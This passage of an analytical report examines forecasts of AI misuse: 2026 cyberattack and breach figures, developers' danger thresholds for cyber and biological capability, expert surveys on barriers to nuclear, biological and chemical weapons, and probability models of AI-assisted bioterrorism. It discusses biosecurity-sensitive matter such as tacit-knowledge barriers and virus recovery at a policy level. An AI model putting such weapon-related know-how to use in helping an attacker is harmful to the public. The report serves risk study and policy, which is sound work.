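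Japan has the most detailed figures. Its Personal Information Protection Commission received 2,094 reports of data breaches between April 1 and October 16, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article. The commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, or about 10 a day. In the first 16 days of October the commission received 830, or about 52 a day.

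That is a fivefold increase in reports, but not necessarily in attacks. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a single attack on November 13, on an information service run by the company Plaid, exposed data from about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed its own report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received from April 1 to October 16. No one knows how many of the breaches involved AI, and Nippon.com reports only that people think many did.

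On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the notice calls the campaigns "SI-enabled", for "super intelligence", because an executive order requires that term. The term does not imply a more advanced kind of AI. The FBI also said that attackers had been misusing one automated hacking tool since at least August.

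Developers had released that tool as open-source software in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search for computers running it between June and late November found 8,427 exposed control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so the total is not a count of attackers. Still, the timing suggests that removing a public tool after people have copied it does little to stop its spread. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were.

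### How the cyber forecasts did

In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known weaknesses, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. The agency's November 2026 report fits the prediction well, but the NCSC hadn't said how large the increase would be, so even a small one would have made the prediction correct.

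The assessment also judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find new flaws and ways to exploit them. The evidence is mixed. AI has helped software makers find so many flaws that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. But the attackers the NCSC observed were using old weaknesses.

Forecasts of timing have been less consistent. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyber operations in months, not years, and the NCSC says the rise in attacks began about three months later. AISI underestimated how fast the models were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that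 trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one.

### From capability to misuse

The time between a demonstrated capability and its misuse depends on which events a forecaster chooses.

| Capability or tool | Observed misuse | Time between |
|---|---|---|
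| A model first finishes AISI's small range, April 2026 | Attackers misuse the open-source tool, by August | About 4 months |
| A model first finishes AISI's small range, April 2026 | AI-assisted attacks rise in the UK, from September | About 5 months |
| A model first finishes AISI's small range, April 2026 | Campaigns against critical infrastructure, by October | About 6 months |
| Release of the open-source tool, July 2026 | Attackers misuse it, by August | Weeks |
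| A model first finishes AISI's small range, April 2026 | Anthropic reports the espionage campaign, autumn 2025 | Misuse came first, by about half a year |

Four to six months is a reasonable estimate for the time between the April test and widespread misuse. The FBI says the misuse dates back to "at least" the months it gives, so it may have started earlier and the true gaps may be shorter. The espionage campaign came before the test because people made its important decisions, so its operators did not need a model that could take over a whole network alone.

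These dates do not prove that the capability shown in April caused the attacks in autumn. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, and the attackers described by the NCSC mostly relied on other models. Open models may have caught up. AISI had estimated that they were 4–7 months behind in cyber, which fits the timing, but it cautioned that this lag did not predict whether they would match the latest jumps. Or the tool released in July may have made existing models easier to use for attacks, in which case the capability shown in April may have had little to do with them. The NCSC's view that such tools gave typical attackers no new capability supports this second explanation.

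The Japanese figures complicate both accounts because monthly reports had already passed 200 in July, before the earliest date the FBI has given for misuse of the tool. Reports may have risen because more companies were storing data with the same few cloud providers or looking harder for breaches. Forecasters also have no comparison group, such as a similar country where attackers could not get AI. The evidence would be stronger if several new capabilities were each followed by misuse after a similar delay, or if investigators recorded AI's role in every incident by the same method before and after a release.

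Cyber attackers began using AI widely within months, which is evidence against any forecast that assumes they will take years to adopt new tools. Whether the delay was four months or six makes little difference to a ten-year forecast.

### What developers declare about their models

AI companies also judge risks before attacks occur, and several publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. In cyber, a model reaches OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", by independently finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) across many well-defended systems. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared its Astra model to be at this level in September 2026. AISI's December results support that rating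 for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI and Anthropic set their risk thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mainly by whether the weapon is known or new. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is at the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human help. Anthropic also has a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons.

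Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November 2026 it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on biological risks, had said of the field as a whole in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, which quotes Guerra, also notes that Anthropic does not offer protein design and some other biology research abilities to general users of its most capable model. The public can therefore do less with that model than its test results might suggest.

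A company may treat a model as having reached a threshold simply because it can't rule out that it has. When OpenAI first applied its "High" level in biology, to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The novice laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit from models of the same generation, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect, so its result is compatible with OpenAI's decision. Because such a declaration is more a precaution than a measurement, a forecaster who uses it to date a real increase in danger may choose a date that is too early.

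Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, which creates a false sense of security. They found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recreating a dangerous virus. They also argue that a motivated person can learn difficult practical tasks, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work and built a bomb.

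The Norwegian case shows that the need for tacit knowledge does not stop everyone, but it is one success from an unknown number of attempts, and it involved explosives, not living organisms. A weapon-maker also needs more than accurate guidance. Brent and McKelvey did not test whether novices could follow the models' advice in a laboratory, and the later trial suggests that most would struggle.

### Why tests might miss a sudden step

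In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. AISI's results on the Zero Energy range give some support to this doubt, because one OpenAI model failed every attempt and the next one tested solved the range in every attempt it finished.

Gradual improvement at each step of a long task can look like a sudden jump if only complete successes are recorded. Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps, as on AISI's small range, and has the same independent chance of success at each. If that chance rises from 90% to 99%, the model's chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3.4% (0.9^32) to 72%.

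Partial scores are useful only while the test is still difficult. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Further gains on the same tests therefore give little idea of how close models are to helping someone make a weapon. A company also cannot safely test whether a model could help with the full process of making a real biological weapon, so it has to infer this from tests with harmless substitutes.

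### What nobody sees

Developers can also look for people trying to misuse their models. Their public threat reports have dealt mostly with hacking, fraud and propaganda, which leave many traces. The reports are less informative about biological and chemical weapons, because a suspicious question may come from a student or a novelist rather than someone trying to build a weapon. Developers can monitor only their own services, not open-weight models running on other people's computers, and illicit resellers can hide who is using a closed model.

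States keep their operations secret, and companies may prefer not to report a breach if the law doesn't require it. Even Japan's count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. Media attention can instead make unrelated events look like part of a wave. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the widespread technology outages in the United States that autumn to technical faults, not attacks.

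Evidence of misuse also arrives late. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on November 3, officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of flaws that software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements measure slightly different things, but they suggest that attacks can increase for two months before the responsible agency reports it publicly. A biological project might go unnoticed by outsiders for years.

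### How little a few quiet years prove

No AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties is publicly known. The rule of three shows how much reassurance that provides. If an event has a yearly chance *f*, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives −*n* ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3. When *f* is small, −ln(1 − *f*) is close to *f*, so:

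f ≈ 3/n

This is a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one event in that time. The approximation is poor for short records, so the table also gives the exact figures.

| Years without an event | Rule of three, per year | Exact upper bound, per year | Ten-year chance at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 95% |
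| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public has had capable chatbots for about four years. Four years without an attack is too short a record to rule out even a 50% yearly risk. It would take about 300 such years to bring the upper bound down to 1% a year. A high upper bound does not mean that a high risk is likely. The rarity of biological attacks before AI and the difficulty of carrying them out are among the reasons to expect a much lower rate, and four years without an attack add very little to those reasons.

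Even these bounds are too optimistic if some attacks go undetected or take time to prepare. If observers detect only half of all attacks, the bound becomes roughly 6/*n*. If an attacker needs two years between getting access to a model and using a weapon, four years without an attack provide only two years of evidence. And if the models that matter first appeared in 2026, there is less than a year of relevant evidence.

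GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The same reasoning applies to attempts to make a biological weapon with AI. Nobody has a count of serious attempts, but if investigators knew of 100 and all had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 3% per attempt.

### Why other weapons may not follow cyber

A failed attempt costs a cyber attacker very little. Suppose each attempt costs $168, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, and has an independent 2% chance of working, a rate invented for this example. Fifty attempts would cost $8,400 and give a 64% chance of at least one success. The attacker could make them all within days by running copies of the model in parallel.

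Suppose a laboratory project has the same 2% chance of success per attempt, but each attempt takes six months and each failure carries a 10% risk of arrest. Ten years allows at most 20 attempts. The overall chance of success is about 16%, and only for someone who can pay for a decade of laboratory work and is willing to keep trying. The chance per attempt is the same in both cases, so much of the difference comes from barriers outside the AI model.

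Many people also have a motive to carry out cyberattacks. Criminals can make money from stolen data and often work from countries where the victim's police can't reach them, so an attack may be worthwhile even if it is detected. Most criminals can't profit from a biological or chemical attack, and suppliers and police may notice when someone buys the materials or equipment. The RAND report therefore recommends controls on materials as well as on AI models and sensitive biological data. The cyber pattern is an even weaker guide to nuclear weapons because they require fissile material.

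Some lessons from cyberattacks may still apply to biological weapons. Cyber attackers took up AI quickly once someone had packaged it in a tool that did much of the work. Automated laboratories or commercial research services could have a similar effect in biology, though their owners could screen customers, which publishers of free software can't do. Biological attacks are also harder to recover from. Organisations can fix a weakness and restore their data after a cyberattack, whereas a single successful release of a contagious disease could spread around the world. Biological weapons would therefore be the greater danger even if AI were misused for them much less often.

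## Expert surveys on which barriers to weapons will last

Attackers have so far misused AI mainly in cyber operations, so analysts who study nuclear, biological and chemical weapons depend heavily on specialists' judgement. Bajema and Zarka divided weapons development into five stages and asked specialists how AI might affect each one over the next five to ten years. In their study, written in September 2025 and published in January 2026, they conclude that AI's effect on the spread of these weapons is evolutionary and "not yet" revolutionary. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for the study.

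### How the study worked

In a year-long project, the researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists and used what they learned to write a survey of about 150 questions. Many used a Likert scale, on which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement, and others were open-ended, with written answers. Respondents saw the sections that matched their expertise or interests and could skip any question. Nuclear questions received 20 to 42 answers each, biological questions 29 to 53 and chemical questions 17 to 34. Experts from government, universities and industry then discussed the findings at a workshop.

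Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured people who advise or support government decision-makers, because they considered much of the literature speculative and knew of few historical cases. These people may know a lot about why weapons programmes fail but, like Lugar's hand-picked panel, may also share the assumptions of one professional community.

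The study was meant to help policymakers who rank threats and allocate resources, so the researchers chose to examine near-term developments rather than "engage in speculative scenario building". Workshop participants did use forecasting techniques to imagine plausible near-term scenarios. The near-term focus makes the study less useful for anyone looking ten years ahead, because rapid AI progress is one of the more speculative possibilities and could change the answers more than anything else.

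### What the experts expected

| Weapon | Where AI should help most | What should stay hard |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Simulating designs, making non-nuclear parts, running enrichment plants more efficiently | Getting fissile material, finding classified data, assembling and maintaining complex systems |
| Biological | Early research and design, automating routine laboratory work | Confirming designs by experiment, keeping an agent alive and effective, delivering it predictably |
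| Chemical | Predicting toxicity, improving production, finding suppliers | Getting large amounts of precursors, handling toxic products safely, weaponisation |

Respondents saw the most immediate danger in operational planning and disinformation for all three kinds of weapon. There was "overwhelming consensus" that AI could produce false information to hamper the public health response to a biological attack. This is a real danger, but it is weak evidence about proliferation, because someone can spread rumours about an outbreak without having a weapon.

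The findings on biological production are harder to interpret. The survey summary describes AI and automation as major "uplifts" for scaling up production, especially for well-funded programmes, but the workshop table lists AI's effect on scaling up as limited. Both could be true if only well-funded programmes benefit, but production is one of the stages where forecasters most need a clear answer.

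Bajema and Zarka sum up the survey by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps capable actors more than it equips novices. But in their tables, the most capable actors do not gain the most. For biological and chemical weapons, they expect the largest gains to go to mid-level actors, such as scientists who know their field but not how to turn an agent into a weapon. For nuclear weapons, they expect AI to help countries starting a programme more than established powers, which have already refined their designs.

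These actors in the middle matter a great deal for proliferation because they don't have the weapon yet but may be close. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill knowledge gaps. If AI could replace one specialist that a chemist's group lacks, the number of capable groups would grow even if AI didn't help beginners.

### Trends and drivers

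The study distinguishes trends, the patterns people can observe and measure today, from drivers, the forces behind them. In biology, the spread of automated equipment is a trend, while investment in biotechnology and the falling cost of DNA synthesis are among the drivers. The distinction is useful for long forecasts because a trend may stop when the force behind it weakens. A forecaster who knows only that automated laboratories are multiplying has little basis for predicting whether they will still be multiplying in 2035.

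However, Bajema and Zarka don't apply the distinction consistently. Most of the nuclear "trends" are things AI "could" do, which nobody can measure yet, and they list gene-editing tools as both a technological and a scientific driver. They also don't estimate how strong each driver is, so their lists help an analyst decide what to watch, but not how much to change a forecast when a listed item changes.

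### Data and materials

The argument that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser" has four premises: AI needs relevant data, which are scarce for weapons; weapons work requires tacit knowledge; it also requires materials that software can't supply; and few people who could build such a weapon want to. A state laboratory with its own data, staff and materials can use AI to work faster, but a novice lacks all three and so has no work for AI to speed up.

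The data premise is strongest for nuclear weapons. The basic science is in open literature, but the important design details are classified. But Bajema and Zarka warn that states are digitising their nuclear data and that hackers could use AI to steal it. The recent success of AI models against a hardened test network makes that warning more serious. Chemical data are easier to find, and companies hold much of the best biological data privately. Commercial research will probably keep producing useful data in both fields, whatever weapons programmes do.

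Materials are also a much stronger barrier for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. AI still can't produce enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas biological work can use common laboratory equipment, as Romero-Severson and colleagues note. The experts cited existing controls on biological materials, but CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the screening of DNA orders as uneven across the industry. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* predicts that machines for making DNA in a customer's own laboratory could become far more capable and accessible. How long the barrier to biological materials lasts will depend partly on whether governments require screening, so a forecast based only on AI progress could be wrong in either direction.

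### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists disagree most about hands-on skill. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice. Brent and McKelvey, whose work RAND published, think people overestimate this barrier. In technical projects, they identify "elements of success" that a language model can put into words. If they are right, some of what people call tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody had written down clearly.

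*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a June 2025 draft, says that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. The final version, from December 2025, softens this slightly and instead challenges the importance of tacit knowledge. That position is easier to defend because it doesn't require showing that such knowledge is unnecessary.

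Both versions rely on the guidance that 2024 models gave for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which is a demanding test of a model's knowledge. But *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, a 2011 paper based on interviews with the group that first synthesised the virus, reports that even virologists who knew the system found the experiment very difficult and slow to repeat. Accurate instructions alone therefore did not make the work easy for experts, at least before they had AI to help with problems along the way.

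Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes the fullest case for the barrier. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Soviet institute sent extensive instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which still took five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff could fill gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local conditions took three more years of testing, and the result still differed from the original.

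Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that tacit knowledge is more than laboratory tips. Some belongs to individuals, who may not know they are doing anything special. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A chatbot could provide tips but could not easily supply a team's shared experience. In a covert programme, secrecy also discourages the open exchange from which people learn.

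The Soviet case is good evidence that documents alone can fail even when professionals use them, but its implications for AI are less clear. The staff at Stepnogorsk couldn't ask their documents about a problem, whereas AI users can describe one and get an answer in seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and give tailored advice by video and audio. The factory also had to produce a weapon for a large military programme, which is harder than many tasks a small group might attempt.

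Part of the disagreement therefore arises because people have different tasks in mind. Brent and McKelvey's evidence concerns recovering a virus, an early step, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's concerns the whole process through to a finished weapon. AI could make recovering a virus easier without making the whole process much easier. The trial with novices was too small to settle the dispute.

Researchers could test this more directly by recreating the Stepnogorsk problem with something harmless. They could give several laboratories the same written procedure, let half of them use AI, and measure how long each took to reproduce the result without help from the people who wrote the procedure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants researchers to observe how scientists use AI in real experiments. Repeating either study every year or two would show whether the barrier was weakening, which old case histories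 and conversations with a single generation of models cannot show.

### Whether people will want these weapons

The experts thought that risk analysts expect too much originality from attackers, most of whom prefer methods they already know. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, supports this view. It finds that terrorists in the years after the September 11 attacks experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality.

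This record comes from a period when better weapons were very hard to make, and easier methods might lead more groups to try. The study lists weaker norms against these weapons and the revival of state programmes among its drivers, and both could increase intent without AI. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, point out that Russia is already using a chemical agent in Ukraine while hypothetical AI-enabled attacks dominate the headlines.

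### Robots and AI scientists

Bajema and Zarka describe several advances that would change their view. AI combined with robots, perhaps including humanoid ones, could do more hands-on work. Models that mastered the basic laws of physics, biology and chemistry could help with more stages of weapons development. Models that matched or exceeded human knowledge in every field might advance science on their own, which would reduce the tacit knowledge people need.

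A robot would have to be very reliable to replace a technician because, as with the 32-step cyber range, a small chance of failure at each step makes a long laboratory procedure unlikely to succeed. A robot that could notice and correct its mistakes would do better. Living cells also vary more than factory parts, so a robot that succeeds in a factory may not succeed in a biology laboratory.

Partial automation could weaken the skill barrier before robots are that reliable. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that partial automation and the spread of AI tools may together make some laboratory skills more widely available.

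Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has already written and run the programs for a laboratory robot, with people working at the bench. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes LabOS, a system that connects AI to smart glasses and robots to assist with experiments as they happen. A beginner wearing such glasses could get advice without describing the problem, which matters because beginners often don't know what to describe. None of the systems covered in that paper has carried out the whole process of making a weapon.

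Bajema and Zarka expect automation to create a need for new tacit knowledge, because someone has to set up the machines and notice when they go wrong. Commercial "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers, could supply that skill along with the equipment. The barrier would then depend largely on how well the laboratories screen their customers and orders, because customers would no longer need to learn the skill themselves. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, notes that some analysts worry about such laboratories, but considers AI-assisted development of biological weapons a distant possibility.

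Protein design is relevant to both the premise that AI needs good data and the condition about AI doing science. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also describes the Virtual Lab, an AI system that designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers then tested the nanobodies in the laboratory. The system relied on specialised biology models, which supports the premise about data but also shows that good data already exist for proteins. General-purpose models may be catching up with specialised ones. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a blog post about a RAND study, reports that language models can design working DNA sequences. The survey's experts warned that design is not the same as capability, because somebody still has to make and test what a model designs.

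AI can do more of the work in research that needs no laboratory. OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of its shorter research tasks by October 2026, and METR thinks AI is probably speeding up the development of its own successors. Forecasts differ on when models might match human knowledge in every field. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that AI will match the best experts by 2030, models would meet that condition about halfway through the survey's ten-year window. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well outside that window.

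In biology, AI had only partly met the study's conditions by December 2026. It could help design proteins and could program a laboratory robot, but people still worked at the bench and judged the results. Nobody can say whether models have "mastered" the laws of nature, because the study doesn't define the term. A more useful condition would specify a test, such as whether a general-purpose robot can complete an unfamiliar cell-growing procedure without help in eight of ten attempts.

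The survey predates some of this evidence. The researchers wrote that within five to ten years AI could move from making existing processes more efficient to enabling new capabilities, so the study does not forecast that today's barriers will last until 2035.

### Why agreement can't be scored

Experts can agree that AI can help automate the production of a weapon and still recommend very different policies. One may think it would save a state programme two weeks, while another thinks it would let dozens of new groups succeed. If a survey asks only whether AI can help, both can tick "agree", and their answers will look like a consensus.

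The question also has no date or probability, so no later event could show that either expert was wrong. A forecast with both can be scored, such as a 40% chance that a commercial laboratory will run a complete cell-growing experiment for a remote customer, with no staff at the bench, by the end of 2030. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.36 if this happened and 0.16 if it didn't. From scores on many such questions, a reader could learn which experts to trust.

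Bajema and Zarka summarize their results with phrases such as "most respondents" and "strong consensus", and don't publish the percentage of people who gave each answer. The exact numbers matter because there were so few respondents. If the respondents were a random sample of experts and 10 of 17 agreed with a statement, a 95% interval for the share of all experts who agree would run from about 36% to 78%. For 32 of 53, it would run from about 47% to 72%. Neither result would establish that most experts agree. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since the respondents were not a random sample.

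Other surveys of experts have similar limits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites interviews with 130 experts, about 76% of whom were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology. Experts in a 2026 study, *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, tended to be more concerned about natural outbreaks than about accidental or deliberate releases. Someone could hold both views and agree with Bajema and Zarka that the main barriers remain, because none of these answers is an estimate of how likely an attack is.

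Agreement scales still have some use because they are quick and cover many topics. The written comments Bajema and Zarka collected also record why people expected a barrier to hold, which Lugar's survey did not cover. Those reasons can help a forecaster choose what to measure, but they can't replace the measurement.

### Scoring technologies as they mature and spread

*Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities* (Del Castello and Willis, RAND, August 2025) presents a repeatable method for tracking how far advances in biotechnology lower the barriers that keep non-state actors from creating biological agents. Experts judge how mature each of eight technologies is now and will be in the near future. Analysts then use those judgements to assess how the technologies change the path to creating an agent.

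Maturity means roughly how well a technology works, and diffusion means how widely it has spread. An instrument might work perfectly but exist in only three laboratories, or be cheap and common but unreliable. The example below shows why it helps to separate the two. Its technologies, scores and five-point scale are invented, and the scale is not RAND's.

| Technology | Maturity, 2025 | Diffusion, 2025 | Maturity, 2027 | Diffusion, 2027 |
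|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between the two rounds, technology A became easier to get but no better, while B improved but did not spread. Export controls or customer checks might slow the spread of A, but they would not have stopped B from improving. An analyst should look at the hardest step as well as the average score. The average rose from 1.8 to 2.5, which suggests that the barriers fell, but if every project needs technology C, no one is any closer to a weapon.

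Repeating the exercise would also test the experts' forecasts. In 2025 they judged how mature the technologies would soon be, so a later panel could compare those judgements with what happened. A survey that measures only agreement with statements doesn't allow this check. The comparison would still depend on expert opinion unless the scale tied each score to something observable, such as the number of suppliers or the price.

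The panel would need to stay fairly stable. If new members replaced half of it and scored everything one point higher than the members they replaced, the average would rise by half a point even if no technology had changed. Organisers could have the old and new members score the same technologies in one overlapping round and adjust for the difference. They would also have to add new technologies without dropping the old ones, or the trend would reflect changes in the list.

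Analysts have already shown that frequent scoring is practical. IDA's *Identifying and Analyzing Future Biotechnology Developments* describes a year-long pilot in which a team searched the scientific literature for new developments that might matter in five to ten years and rated them each month for maturity, surprise and military use. This works well for finding technologies that belong on RAND's list, but it doesn't show how quickly any one barrier is falling, because the team rated different discoveries each month.

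Even a reliable maturity score doesn't give the probability of an attack. A rise from two to three might leave the risk unchanged or double it, and there have been too few attacks to tell which. Scores are more useful when governments decide beforehand what they will do at each level. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, about 25 experts at a 2025 workshop in Paris strongly supported "if-then" rules of this kind and the use of measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) links specific dangerous capabilities to policy responses, including preparations that can begin before a tool reaches the threshold.

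Such rules can be checked, because a tool either reaches a well-defined threshold or doesn't, but someone has to keep measuring for years. Arnold and Mauroni report that in 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents involving non-state actors. The team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

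## Probability forecasts of an AI-assisted biological attack

Technology maturity scores can show that a barrier is weakening, but a government deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know how much more likely an attack has become. Forecasters have used two methods to estimate the annual probability of a biological attack given a particular AI capability. One is to ask people how likely a disaster would be if AI reached that capability. The other is to divide an attack into steps, estimate each step and multiply the results.

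### Asking people directly

The largest survey of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios, in most of which AI had reached a stated level on some test by early 2026.

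The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. Several other capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount. The superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

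Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the institute recruited partly from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, whose members may worry about the subject more than other biologists do. Lugar's panel may also have overrepresented people who were worried about its subject.

The two medians also reveal something about timing. The overall forecast should be the weighted average of the forecasts with and without a pass:

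0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × x

Here *p* is the chance that AI passes the test by early 2026, and *x* is the risk if it doesn't. Even if *x* were zero, *p* could be at most 20%. Group medians need not be consistent with one another, but the experts did think an early pass was unlikely. Most expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025. According to an article on Wish Pittsburgh, the survey had run from December 2024 to February 2025, so the forecasts were out of date within about two months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also reached a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

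Taken literally, the survey implies that the median expert's forecast should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But some months after o3's result, the median in the institute's survey about the novice laboratory trial was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader outcome and before respondents learned how the novices had done. The groups may have differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Passing the test also probably meant less than people had imagined when it seemed five years away.

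Forecasts that assume hands-on success have been steadier. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the later survey, Parry and colleagues found a median of 1.3% if half of the people in a repeat of the novice trial completed the core tasks. In the original trial, 5.2% of the people with AI completed them, so on the evidence of mid-2025 models, neither condition is close to being met.

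The median forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% summarize very different views of the danger. The middle half of the later group's answers covered a 200-fold range. In the 2025 survey, the same respondents also answered questions about the separate steps of an attack. Their estimates of how many science graduates could make a virus differed by several orders of magnitude, and they split into two camps on whether anyone already knows of a pathogen design that could start an epidemic.

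### What safeguards might achieve

The survey also asked how safeguards would change the risk in the 1.25% scenario. The median expert lowered the annual risk to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of frontier models closed and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and if major economies required DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the annual risk, or about 90%.

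That comparison makes the safeguards look slightly better than they are, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. With screening in place, the risk without AI should therefore be below 0.3%.

A more serious problem is that the safeguards rely on closed weights. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, and anyone can use them "outside any regulatory regime" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Screening would still work against someone using an open model, because they would have to order the DNA from a supplier. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends a central screening system and federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. These measures would also apply whatever model an attacker used. Forecasters who expect capable open models to keep appearing should put more weight on these physical controls than on the 0.4% figure.

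### Building an estimate from steps

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI and a co-author of the 2025 survey, built a model that shows how its estimate is derived. The model, published in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a lower threshold than the survey's.

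For each type of person, the model multiplies five quantities:

annual risk = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic

Operational success means overcoming obstacles that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The expected deaths per year are the annual risk multiplied by the deaths in a typical epidemic.

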